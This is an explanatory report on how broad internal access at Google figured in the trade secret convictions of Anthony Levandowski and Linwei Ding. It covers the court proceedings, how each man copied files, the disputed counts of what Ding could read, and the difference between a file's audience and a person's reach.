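# Internal access in the Levandowski–Waymo and Linwei Ding trade secret cases

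## What happened in the two cases, and what does "broad internal access" mean?

Federal courts in San Francisco convicted Anthony Levandowski in 2020 and Linwei Ding in 2026 of stealing trade secrets from Google, where both had been engineers. Levandowski took secrets about Google's self-driving cars, and Ding took secrets about its AI chips and supercomputers. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. Google had given each man an account that could open the files he took. Companies have good reasons to give engineers broad access, since an engineer who can read a colleague's design can reuse it or spot mistakes in it. Broad access also makes theft easier, and the two cases give some idea of how much.

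Levandowski joined Google in 2007 and helped start Project Chauffeur, the self-driving car project that became the company Waymo in December 2016. He led its work on lidar, the laser sensors the cars use to measure their distance from surrounding objects. In December 2015 he copied about 14,000 files from the server that held the project's hardware designs, and over the next few weeks he took a smaller number of documents from a shared drive. He resigned without notice in January 2016 and co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought that August.

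Ding started at Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job included writing software that made graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account. The trade secrets among them covered Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs), its GPU systems, its custom networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, was emailing him about a job as its chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai and was running it while still employed by Google.

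The number 14,000 appears in both cases by coincidence. Levandowski took about 14,000 files. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that Ding took 1,255 documents, which prosecutors estimated at 14,000 pages. Prosecutors in both cases picked out particular items, the charged files, and did not try to prove that everything taken was a trade secret. There were 33 charged files for Levandowski and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 105 charged documents for Ding.

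### The case against Levandowski

In February 2017, before the government went to court, Waymo sued Uber and Otto, but not Levandowski himself, accusing them of taking and using its trade secrets. Judge William Alsup, who heard the suit, referred the matter to federal prosecutors that May, and Uber fired Levandowski the same month. The civil trial opened in February 2018, and the companies settled in less than a week. Waymo received a stake in Uber then worth about $245 million, and Uber promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Uber did not admit to using any of Waymo's trade secrets, and no jury decided whether it had.

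In August 2019 prosecutors announced an indictment of Levandowski on 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. In March 2020 he agreed to plead guilty to one count, which concerned a shared-drive document the team used to track the project's weekly progress. In the same agreement he admitted downloading the 14,000 design files, the better-known part of the theft, but the conviction does not cover them.

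Judge Alsup sentenced Levandowski in August 2020 to 18 months in prison and called the theft the biggest trade secret crime he had seen. Alsup let him delay reporting to prison because of the pandemic. Levandowski never went, because President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, in the last hours of Trump's first term.

### The case against Ding

The first indictment of Ding was much narrower than the one that went to trial. Tucker (2024) reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* that Ding was arrested in Newark, California, in March 2024 and charged with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 a grand jury replaced that indictment with a superseding one containing 14 counts. It sorted the material into seven categories and charged each category twice, once as theft of trade secrets and once as economic espionage. Economic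 espionage involves the same taking of secrets as theft, but the thief must also intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft.

A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The economic espionage convictions stood for less than seven months.

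Ding's lawyers had asked Judge Vince Chhabria to acquit him on all counts or order a new trial. Chhabria refused in June, according to *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), a notice from the legal news service MLex. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, but postponed ruling on the espionage counts.

The order of events on those counts troubled Chhabria. The jury had heard that Ding uploaded the trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023. At a post-trial hearing covered by Courthouse News, Chhabria told prosecutors that he could hardly infer Ding's intent in April from what Ding did that autumn. They answered that a reasonable jury could find that Ding already planned to partner with the state in May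 2022. They also pointed to December 2023, when Ding moved the files from his cloud account to his own laptop. Chhabria replied that they had never presented that download to the jury as a theft.

On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his ruling, which described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The acquittal changes very little for the question of access, because it depended on whom Ding meant to help and left in place the jury's finding that he stole trade secrets in all seven categories.

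The defence then asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Chhabria's sentence was harsher, though far below the maximum. On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000.

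On 19 October 2026 the State Department also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) names them as Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, the Beijing investor that had given Zhisuan its seed funding. Ding is not on the list. The sanctions on one of the MiraclePlus funds block all its property and prohibit transactions with it, except for importing goods, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). Beijing objected strongly, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. Ding was by then appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, so the theft convictions could still be overturned.

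### Permissions, and what limits them

Both men started with read access, which is permission to open and copy a file but not change it. A computer displays a file by copying its contents to the screen, so anyone who can read a file can usually keep a copy, unless another control prevents it.

Need-to-know is the rule that people may read only what their current work requires. How much it limits access depends on how strictly a company interprets "requires". According to the US Department of Justice's indictment of Ding, Google restricted the charged material to a subset of employees "whose job duties related to the subject matter". This limit is looser than need-to-know, because an engineer's duties can relate to a whole data centre while their current work requires only a few dozen documents about it.

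Segmentation means dividing files into parts with separate permissions, so that access to one part does not give access to the others. A hardware project might keep the design of each circuit board in its own folder with its own list of permitted readers. Under a need-to-know rule, people are added to a list only if their work requires those files. A company can segment its files without following this rule. If managers add every engineer to every list, every engineer can still read every folder.

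Data loss prevention software acts later, when someone transfers company data to an outside account or device. It logs, flags or blocks the transfer without changing anyone's permissions. A log helps investigators afterwards, a flag can prompt someone to look while the copying is still going on, and only a block stops the file from leaving. The indictment says Google's system "monitored and logged certain data transfers".

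### Two meanings of "broad access"

"Broad internal access" can mean that many people can read a given file, or that one person can read many files. In this report, a file's audience is the number of people who can read it, and a person's reach is the amount of material their permissions let them read.

Imagine a battery company with 1,000 engineers in 200 teams of five. Each team keeps 50 files that only its members can read, so each of the 10,000 files has an audience of 5 people, and each engineer has a reach of 50 files. If the company opens one file, its electrolyte recipe, to all its engineers, the recipe's audience grows from 5 to 1,000, but no engineer's reach grows by more than one file. Suppose the company instead keeps the recipe closed and hires Maria to make all the parts fit together, with permission to read everything. Each file then has an audience of only 6, which looks like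 tight control, but Maria can take all 10,000 files.

Across a whole company, the two measures do move together, because the audiences of all the files and the reach of all the people add up to the same total, the number of pairings of a person with a file that person can read. With Maria on the staff, that total is 60,000, whether counted as 10,000 files with 6 readers each or as 1,000 engineers with 50 files each plus her 10,000. A company that opens everything to everyone therefore widens both at once, which is probably why people use one phrase for both. But a theft involves one person and particular files, and we can learn almost nothing about those from the company-wide total.

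Audience and reach call for different remedies. Audience determines how many people could have stolen a certain file, and reach determines how much one thief could have taken. Restricting the recipe to the team that wrote it does nothing about a thief on that team. Levandowski and Ding both worked on the systems whose secrets they took, which makes it hard to draw a simple lesson from their cases. A need-to-know rule removes only the access a job doesn't require, so if Maria needs all 10,000 files, it removes nothing. The questions for each man are therefore how far his permissions went and how much of that access his work required.

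### Neither theft was a copy of Google's main code repository

Google keeps most of its source code in one enormous repository, a server that stores files and their past versions, and most of its engineers can read most of that code. This is probably the best-known example of broad internal access, and it is broad in both senses. Nothing in the public record shows that Levandowski or Ding copied the repository.

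Levandowski's 14,000 files came from a separate server, which ran the version control software Subversion (SVN) and held Project Chauffeur's circuit board designs. His other files came from the shared drive. In Ding's case, the US Department of Justice's seven categories consist of chip specifications, design documents and similar technical details. Several concern software, but none is described as a body of source code. The phrase "Google source files" in the indictment refers, in context, to the original documents Ding copied from, whatever they contained. Prosecutors described the rest of his 1,000-odd files only as confidential information, so some may contain code. Even if they were all code, they would be a tiny fraction of the shared codebase. The two thefts are direct evidence about a project's design server and a company's internal documents, and they apply to the shared codebase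 only by analogy.

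## How was Levandowski able to copy the whole design repository?

Levandowski asked for an account on Project Chauffeur's design server, received one, and logged in once. The account let him read every file on the server, and the project's engineers normally copied all of them to their own laptops. Neither Waymo nor the prosecutors accused him of guessing a password, borrowing a colleague's login or exploiting a software flaw. Until he transferred the files off his work laptop, he had done only what a newly hired circuit designer would have done on the server.

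### The design server and its users

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019), the project's engineers designed hardware with computer-aided design software and kept the drawings and schematics on the SVN server, which ran on Google's network. Other material, such as presentations and spreadsheets, was stored on the shared Google Drive.

According to Courthouse News' *Subpoenas Quashed in Waymo v. Uber Driverless Car War*, Sasha Zbrozek, an engineer on the project, designed the SVN server and was still administering it during the civil lawsuit. Jeong's *I'm not so sure Waymo's going to win against Uber* quotes an email in which Zbrozek described the contents as electronics designs, schematics, circuit board layouts and the library of components that engineers used to create them. By that description, the server held the electronics for the whole car, including the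 lidar, and the software that drives the car was stored elsewhere.

An employee who wanted access to the repository had to email the administrator for a username and password. The indictment mentions no other step, such as a manager's approval or a stated reason for wanting access. Alsup (2017), in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, described further protections when he granted Waymo part of the court order it wanted against Uber. Google encrypted all traffic to and from the server. It also checked each connection against a list of authorised users, which it audited regularly, and this was a real barrier. Users also needed a program called TortoiseSVN, but that was not much of a barrier because anyone can download it free.

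Neither Alsup nor the prosecutors said how many people had access to the repository. Waymo had more than 600 employees when it became a separate company, a year after the theft, which is a rough upper limit. The true number was probably well below 600, because people who write driving software or run test cars have little use for circuit board files.

### What a checkout copies

Engineers who use Subversion edit copies of the files on its server. To get these copies, they do a checkout, in which they give the program the address of the repository, or of any folder inside it, and the program copies everything below that address to their computer. They then send their changes back to the server. When they later want their colleagues' newest work, the program fetches only what has changed.

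TortoiseSVN also lets users browse the repository's folders and open a single file. But circuit board designers need working copies on their own machines, so large downloads are routine, and a thief's checkout leaves much the same trace as one by an engineer setting up a new laptop.

The project's engineers copied the whole repository, although Subversion would have let them copy only the folder for the board they were working on. "We all do full checkouts," Zbrozek told Waymo's lawyers, in a message that Courthouse News quotes. One likely reason is that a board design can depend on parts in the component library, which is stored elsewhere in the repository. Copying everything saves an engineer from working out which other folders a design needs. It was also easy, because the whole repository came to less than 10 gigabytes.

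A checkout copies the current version of each file and leaves past versions on the server, so "the whole repository" means all of its current contents. Judging by the file paths in the indictment, the team gave each revision of a circuit board its own numbered folder, so a full checkout would still have included old designs. Waymo's *Complaint* (2017) lists specifications for each version of every generation of its lidar circuit boards among the files Levandowski took.

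### The copying, October 2015 to January 2016

Levandowski started with the drive, downloading at least 20 files from it straight to his personal laptop between October 2015 and January 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment. One, downloaded on 19 November, was a presentation about a fibre laser the project had designed for its lidar.

He turned to the design server in early December. Alsup recounts that on 3 December he used his work laptop to search the company intranet for "chauffeur svn login" and "chauffeur svn eee setup". At about the same time he asked for a username and password. Alsup wrote in May 2017 that Levandowski put TortoiseSVN on the laptop on 11 December. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2020), citing testimony from the 2018 trial, puts the download about a week earlier. Both would be right if he downloaded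 the installer first and ran it on 11 December. Either way, he had arranged his access several days in advance.

Levandowski logged in only once, on 11 December, and copied the repository to his work laptop. The Los Angeles Times' *Trade secret files could be stored anywhere, witnesses in Waymo-Uber trial say* gives the exact count as 14,107 files. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Requests That Federal Judge Block Uber From Operating Its Self-Driving Tech* describes a sworn declaration by Gary Brown, a forensic security engineer at Google, who put the download at 9.7 gigabytes, including 2 from lidar folders. Brown explained that when a device connects to a Google service, Google's logs can identify the device and record what its user does, including downloads from a repository. Levandowski had made this easy by using a company laptop. When lawyers questioned him under oath, Brown also said that network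 traffic corroborated the download.

Uber did not deny that Levandowski had taken the files. Prosecutors and Waymo both wrote that he took everything on the server, and Uber's explanation of the download also depended on the whole repository having been copied automatically.

Levandowski ran the lidar part of the project, but only about a fifth of the data came from lidar folders. Some of the rest, especially the component library, must have been useful for lidar work too, so a fifth is the minimum share related to his job. It is still hard to see why he would have needed all of the remaining 7.7 gigabytes.

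Three days later, on 14 December, he connected a memory card to the work laptop for about eight hours and moved the files to his personal MacBook. At a hearing in September 2017, Waymo's lawyers said that they had traced all but seven of the 14,000 files to that computer, and that the files disappeared from it the same day (Kendall, 2017, *Hearing offers peek at what Uber stands to lose in Waymo trial*). By then he may have had other copies. Andy Crain, a forensic expert who testified for Waymo, said Levandowski had packed the data into a single bundle and copied it to at least two external storage devices, possibly more. Crain could not identify one of the devices.

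On 18 December Levandowski wiped the work laptop by installing a new operating system. According to Waymo, he then used the machine for a few minutes and never again. On 20 December he met Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, and the next day he uploaded lidar files to his personal Dropbox account. Prosecutors did not say how many files he uploaded or whether they came from the server or the drive.

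He went back to the drive on 4 January 2016 and took about five files, including instructions for calibrating and testing the lidar. He met Uber executives the same day. On 11 January he took the weekly tracking document that he later pleaded guilty to stealing. The U.S. Department of Justice describes it in its memorandum as a 61-page spreadsheet that set out the project's quarterly goals and listed technical problems its engineers had solved. He last opened it on 24 February, four weeks after he resigned.

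On the drive, unlike on the design server, Levandowski already had access through his normal company login and could export documents directly to a computer that Google did not own. Prosecutors wrote that only Google employees could open the drive, but did not say whether that meant the project's staff or a larger group. Levandowski also had better reasons to use the drive than the server. The tracking document, whose full title was "Chauffeur TL weekly updates" ("TL" presumably stands for team lead or tech lead), listed technical goals for each of the project's teams, and anyone running the lidar team would have had to read it.

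Exporting a document from the drive was not suspicious in itself either. Sameer Kshirsagar, a Waymo manager who followed Levandowski to Otto, exported five documents in the weeks before he left. He swore that he exported them for his work at Waymo and took no copies with him.

### Zbrozek's emails and testimony

The best evidence about how people used the server comes from Zbrozek, who ran it. He emailed Waymo's lawyers in 2016, while they were looking into Levandowski's activity, and what he wrote was unfavorable to Waymo. He also testified on the fourth day of the civil trial in February 2018.

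In one of them, as Jeong quotes it, he wrote that the team had thought the material "low-value enough that we had even considered hosting it off Google infrastructure". In others he told the lawyers that Levandowski's checkout did not "ring the alarm bells for me" and complained that their investigation had "a chilling effect on being a hardware engineer". He wrote that everybody did full checkouts and that he was uncomfortable seeing lawyers treat one as suspicious.

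On the witness stand, Zbrozek took back part of this. He testified that the server "contains all the electronics we need for a self-driving car" and clearly had a lot of value. He said his earlier remark reflected how the company treated hardware as a "second-class citizen" compared with software and algorithms, which did not make it worthless. He also said that he didn't know what a trade secret was, and that he had never told his boss the contents were confidential because it was obvious and his boss already knew. Uber's side suggested that Waymo had coached him. It revealed in court that the day before Waymo sued, a Waymo lawyer had told Zbrozek that Google wanted him to say everything on the server was confidential.

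Arturo Gonzalez, a lawyer for Uber, then suggested to Zbrozek that he did not know whether anyone monitored logins or checkouts. "No," Zbrozek replied, according to Courthouse News. "But nobody monitors when you get water from the fridge either." Google's logs recorded the download, and Brown found it there about ten months later. Someone at Google may have been checking those logs for unusual checkouts in December 2015, but Zbrozek, the server's administrator, did not know of it.

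Zbrozek's opinion of the files' value changed between the emails and the trial, but it matters mostly for whether the files were trade secrets. His account of checkouts is more reliable because he knew the server better than anyone, and he gave that account to his own employer's lawyers before there was a lawsuit, even though it was unhelpful to the company. If he was right, every hardware engineer on the project had copied the whole repository, the act at the centre of the case.

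### Could the download have been an accident?

At the hearing in September 2017, Uber's lawyer Gonzalez argued that Levandowski might have taken the files without meaning to, because the server automatically copies documents to an employee's computer the first time that person uses it. "There could actually be an innocent explanation here," he said. At the trial he went further and said that the entire repository downloads every time an employee logs on.

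The account given at trial describes Subversion incorrectly. Logging in copies nothing until the user starts a checkout, and later updates fetch only the changes. The September account is closer to the truth. It seems likely that the project's setup instructions gave new users the address of the whole repository, since everyone did full checkouts. If so, a beginner who followed them would have downloaded every file, whether he wanted them or not.

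Alsup was not convinced. "He's the head guy, and suddenly he becomes a dumbo," he said at the hearing, as Kendall reports. He also asked why, if the download was so innocent, Levandowski had not come to court to say so. Levandowski had invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

In their 2020 memorandum on the download, U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors focused on whether Levandowski had a work reason to use the server, rather than on how the software worked. They noted that he was a high-level manager and not a regular user. He used the server once, with a login and software he had obtained about a week earlier, while he was in serious negotiations with Uber and recruiting colleagues to leave with him. The prosecutors concluded that he could not have wanted the files for his work at Google.

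In a list of questions it planned to ask Levandowski at trial, Waymo (2017) claimed that he had never installed the software before and that it played no part in his regular duties. Waymo also claimed that he visited Uber's headquarters in San Francisco on 2, 4 and 11 December, and that the last visit, a meeting of about an hour, was on the afternoon of the download. These were a litigant's assertions, and Levandowski never answered the questions. But Waymo cited Uber's own log of its conversations with him, and the intranet searches fit the claim that he was new to the server, since a regular user would not need to look up how to log in.

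Before his sentencing, Levandowski tried to have the history of his dealings with Uber removed from the court's report on his offence. According to the prosecutors, he objected only that nobody had tested it by cross-examination, and did not say that it was inaccurate. They replied that emails and sworn testimony supported it.

The accident argument can explain why he took as many as 14,107 files, but not why he moved them to his own computer three days later and then wiped the laptop. An employee who had copied too much by mistake could have deleted the extra files. Pierre-Yves Droz, a colleague on the lidar team, said in a sworn statement that Levandowski told him on 5 January that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar technology at his new company. Courthouse News' *Former Waymo Engineer Pleads Guilty to Stealing Company Trade Secrets* reports that Levandowski admitted in his plea agreement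 to transferring the design files to his personal computer. His admission about purpose concerned only the documents from the drive, so no verdict or plea established what he intended when he copied the repository on 11 December.

Uber and the prosecutors could both have been partly right. Levandowski may have gone to the server intending to steal the lidar designs, and downloaded the rest because a normal checkout included it. The prosecutors themselves wrote that he took the repository "indiscriminately". A thief who followed the project's usual practice would have downloaded the same 14,107 files whether he wanted only the lidar boards or everything.

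### What the login list controlled

Waymo's complaint described the server as accessible only on a need-to-know basis. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the server required an account, which Levandowski apparently lacked for most of his time on the project. As far as anyone has shown, he ran the lidar team without logging in to the server that held its circuit board designs before December 2015. If he had managed without an account until then, his work can hardly have required one that month.

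Levandowski got an account anyway, within about a week of looking up how. It is hard to blame Zbrozek, because a request from the head of lidar to see the hardware designs sounds proper, and few administrators would have questioned it. In practice, it seems people on the project could have an account if they asked. That kept the number of people with access small compared with the tens of thousands who worked at Google, and it would have stopped a curious employee in another department.

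Once Levandowski was approved to use this server, he could read every file on it. Neither side in the lawsuit described an account that could open only some of the folders. If Zbrozek's colleagues all did full checkouts, they all had permission to read everything. Anyone who approved Levandowski's access to the 2 gigabytes in the lidar folders also approved his access to the other 7.7 gigabytes.

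## What did Ding take, and how many colleagues could read it?

Ding copied documents from Moma, the internal website where Google's employees look up company documents, using permissions he already had. As far as anyone has reported, he did not request any access, whereas Levandowski had to ask for an account before he could copy the design server. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of getting around any permissions. The two sides disagreed about how many of his colleagues had the same permissions. Prosecutors described a restricted group, while Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents.

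### Ding's job and what he could read

The Wire China describes Ding as a mid-level software engineer. He had worked at Marvell and Cadence, two American companies in the chip design business, so he also knew something about hardware. At Google he worked on what US prosecutors called the "software platform", the layers of software that instruct the machines in a data centre.

An AI data centre needs this software because the largest AI models do not fit on one chip. Engineers connect thousands of chips, and the software divides the work among them and moves data between them. One part of Google's platform, the Cluster Management System, decides which jobs run on which machines and in what order. The Wire China reports that, besides his GPU software, Ding worked on TPUs and on clustering, or linking chips so that they act as one computer.

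The prosecutors wrote that because of these duties, Google authorised Ding to read confidential information about its AI data centres, including the hardware, the software platform, and the AI models and applications that ran on them. That covers nearly everything in the data centres. An engineer who tunes software for GPUs needs to know a good deal about the machines it runs on, and probably something about the models, but permissions this wide are looser than need-to-know.

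Nobody has published a count of the documents Ding could open on Moma. He could open at least as many as he took, and possibly many times more.

### The seven categories of charged documents

Together, the seven categories describe an AI supercomputer, from the inside of a chip to the software that runs the whole system. Three of them cover TPUs.

The most detailed TPU documents were specifications for the chip's four main parts. The TensorCore does most of the arithmetic. The BarnaCore or SparseCore (prosecutors used both names) handles sparse computation, in which most of the numbers are zeros that the chip skips to save time. The other two connect the chip to fast memory and to other TPUs. The specifications included instruction sets, which list the basic commands a chip can carry out.

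Another TPU category describes the larger hardware. Google puts several TPUs in a machine and several machines in a rack, then connects the racks into a supercomputer. The last TPU category consists of design documents for the software that manages each chip's resources, passes data between chips and assigns groups of chips to different jobs.

Two other categories of trade secrets concern GPUs. Google buys its GPUs from another company, so these secrets cover what it builds around the chips rather than the chip design. One category covers the hardware, which includes custom machines that hold several GPUs and a system that connects thousands of them and supplies their power and cooling. The other covers the software that makes those GPUs work together.

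The last two categories concern Google's SmartNIC, a custom network card. It takes over work that a computer's main processor would otherwise do to send and receive data. One category contains specifications for a component of the card's chip that moves large amounts of data with little delay, and the other contains design documents for the card's software.

Prosecutors first divided the material differently. In the March 2024 indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice charged Ding with taking specifications for TPU version 4, TPU version 6, Google's GPU systems and the Cluster Management System, and did not mention the SmartNIC. Google did not announce a sixth-generation TPU until May 2024, a year after Ding's last upload in the series, so he had taken specifications for a chip the public did not know about. Prosecutors said he took the Cluster Management System specifications around 1 June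 2022. A year later he was running Zhisuan, which proposed to build a cluster management system.

Prosecutors replaced the indictment a second time in September 2025. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer faces new US indictment in AI trade theft case* (2025), that version kept the seven categories and the 14 counts.

### How much of it did his work require?

The GPU software documents were clearly relevant to Ding's job, and the GPU hardware documents described the machines his software ran on. If he also worked on TPUs and clustering, he had some reason to read about TPU systems and their software. The internal specifications of the TPU and of the SmartNIC's chip are harder to connect with his duties, because programmers who manage large groups of chips can usually rely on other software to handle each chip's basic commands. But engineers trying to get the best performance from a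 chip sometimes need that detail, and they often start writing software for a chip before it exists, so even the version 6 documents may have had a proper use.

No report of the trial mentions a witness who went through the documents and explained which ones Ding needed for his work. The two sides gave the jury accounts that imply different answers. Ding's lawyers said the notes he copied were personal and meant to help him remember work he had done at Google. If so, the documents were part of his job, and a need-to-know rule would still have let him read most of them.

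Assistant US Attorney Molly Priedeman said in her closing argument that Ding wanted more than "what his knowledge and experience could get him". According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), the government's experts testified that the documents would let him skip much of the process of designing an AI supercomputer. If the prosecution was right, he took knowledge that he had not gained through his own work, which suggests that his permissions went well beyond his needs.

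One small piece of evidence favours the prosecutors. Before the uploads began, a recruiter told Ding that the Chinese company Meituan had turned him down because he lacked experience in GPU research and development. That is one employer's opinion, passed on second-hand, and Ding could still have worked on GPU software every day. The lawyers had little reason to settle the matter because the theft charges did not depend on it. Even if Ding needed to read the documents, nobody had permitted him to keep copies in a private account.

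### When he uploaded the files, and how many there were

Ding copied the contents of documents into personal notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a private Google account. This method made the uploads harder for Google to notice. According to the US Department of Justice, he made the first upload on 21 May 2022 and the last on 2 May 2023.

Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day, according to The Wire China. Further uploads in June and July brought the total to nearly 600, including 55 that prosecutors later charged as trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that he uploaded a second batch of charged documents in 2023, around the time he was founding his own company. By subtraction, the second batch should have contained about 50 charged documents.

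The theft counts in the February 2025 indictment cover about 1 June 2022 to 17 April 2023. The 129 files from 21 May may therefore not include any of the charged documents, although The Wire China describes that day as the first alleged theft of trade secrets.

These are the dates on which documents left Google, and Ding may have opened some of them much earlier. He had taken notes on his work laptop since his first day in 2019, on subjects from data centres to a self-help book, and he is very unlikely to have written all 129 of the first files on the day he uploaded them. Prosecutors said in their closing argument that he had copied and uploaded documents over 18 months ending in April 2023, which would mean he started in late 2021. That fits the other dates if prosecutors were counting from when he began copying. Any delay between opening a document and uploading it also makes it harder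 to judge whether he needed it, because he could have opened it for a proper reason in 2021 and stolen it a year later.

Ding was in China for five months of this period, from late October 2022 to late March 2023. According to the indictment, Google automatically limited the network access of employees who travelled there, so he should have had less access during the trip. The prosecutors did not explain what the limits blocked, or say which uploads, if any, he made while he was away. The limits cannot have blocked all his access on a later trip, because in early December 2023, while he was in China again, he uploaded 66 more files from his work computer to a second private account.

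Reports of the case give different totals, mostly because they count different things or count at different times. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the most exact total for the main series of uploads, 1,255 documents.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 500 files | An early count of the main uploads | U.S. Department of Justice, March 2024 |
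| More than 1,000 files | A later count of the same uploads | US Department of Justice, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents | The government's final count of the same uploads | Courthouse News |
| About 14,000 pages | The length of the 1,255 documents | Courthouse News |
| 4,374 screenshots | Images within those pages | The Wire China |
| 2,425 pages | Pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets | The Wire China |
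| 105 documents | The charged documents | Bloomberg Government |
| 66 files | The separate uploads of December 2023 | The Wire China |

The charged documents made up about 8% of the documents and 17% of the pages that Ding uploaded in the main series. They averaged 23 pages each, compared with 11 for the series as a whole.

A few reported figures don't match the others. Bloomberg Government reported that a prosecutor said in opening statements that Ding transferred over 14,000 files. "Files" is almost certainly a mistake for "pages", because every other detailed account gives about 14,000 pages and a little over 1,200 documents. Some reports also mention "thousands" of documents, which may refer to files on Ding's work laptop. The Wire China reports that he deleted thousands of PDF files from it in December 2023. The indictments count only "unique" files in his private account, so the laptop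 may have held duplicates or notes unrelated to Google's secrets.

After the trial, Ding's lawyers gave yet another count, 112 alleged trade secrets, and said the jury had found 97 of them unproved. These figures come from a motion described in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). The lawyers used them again a month later, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). Neither summary explains the difference between 112 and 105. Perhaps some documents appeared in more than one category.

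All these totals count the files Ding made. He assembled his notes from text and screenshots, so one of his PDFs could contain half of a Google document or pieces of several. Google's permissions applied to the originals, so to find out how many people could read a charged document, someone would first have had to work out which original or originals it came from. The copying made that harder. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that it removed details such as the authors' names and the internal folder.

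### Could 160,000 people open the documents?

Prosecutors wrote in both March 2024 and February 2025 that only employees with related duties could open the charged secrets, but they did not say how many employees that was. They described Ding's duties as related to AI data centres as a whole. If Google gave access to everyone whose duties fit that description, thousands of engineers could have opened the documents.

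In his closing argument on 28 January 2026, Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said that over 160,000 Google employees could access many of the 105 documents. Bloomberg Government's report on the verdict describes the 160,000 as employees and contractors.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 190,000 employees at the end of 2022. A group of 160,000 must have included many people in sales, law, finance and other departments whose work had nothing to do with AI chips, so its members can't have been chosen for their connection to the subject. It looks more like the result of a default setting that lets nearly everyone at the company open a document unless its author restricts it.

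The two claims contradict each other only for the documents Fondo had in mind. He said "many", which might mean 30 documents or 90. Google could have restricted the chip specifications, for example, and left general descriptions of its GPU systems open to the whole company. But the prosecutors claimed that Google restricted the charged secrets in all seven categories, which was too broad if Fondo was right about even a few documents.

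An indictment is an accusation and a closing argument is one side's summary of the case, so neither is evidence in itself. But lawyers are supposed to rely in closing on evidence the jury has heard, and the 160,000 figure probably came from a Google witness or record. Inventing it would also have been risky, because the prosecutors had Google's help. So it seems likely that at least some of the charged documents were open that widely, though how many is unknown.

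The published accounts of the trial do not include an answer from Google. Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a list of short summaries of its coverage, mentions a Google security manager who testified about how Ding got past the company's monitoring, and an MIT computer science professor whom prosecutors questioned to show that the technology was nonpublic and extremely valuable. The professor's testimony would help against another defence argument, that Google had already published some of the information in patents. It doesn't help with the 160,000, because a document that almost everyone at Google can open may still be unknown outside the company.

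James Pooley, an intellectual property lawyer due to testify for the defence about how companies protect trade secrets, might have filled some of this gap. In December 2025 Judge Chhabria limited his testimony to general best practices and the tradeoffs companies face in designing protections, according to MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025). Pooley could not give his opinion of Google's own practices. Facts about who could open the documents had to come from other witnesses or from exhibits, and Ding's lawyers had to compare Google's practices with best practice themselves.

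The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty* quotes John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, as saying after the verdict that Ding had "abused his privileged access". That description is fair if only data centre engineers could open the documents. It is strange for any document that 160,000 people could open, because Ding could have read it in a different job at Google, such as accounting.

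The missing count matters because it would show where the weakness lay. If the whole company could open a document, too many people had access to it, whereas if only data centre staff could, the problem was how much Ding himself could open. Google presumably has the permission settings for the originals, or had them in 2024 when it investigated. A list of the 105 documents with the number of people who could open each one would settle most of the dispute, but no such list has been made public.

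### Google's confidentiality labels

Ding's lawyers also criticised how Google labelled its documents, and said that some of the 105 had no confidentiality notice. Fondo told the jury that Google's employees "weren't labeling things correctly" and that "no one seemed to know what the system was". His colleague Lora Krsulich had given an example of the opposite mistake in her opening statement, a cartoon image that someone had marked "Confidential".

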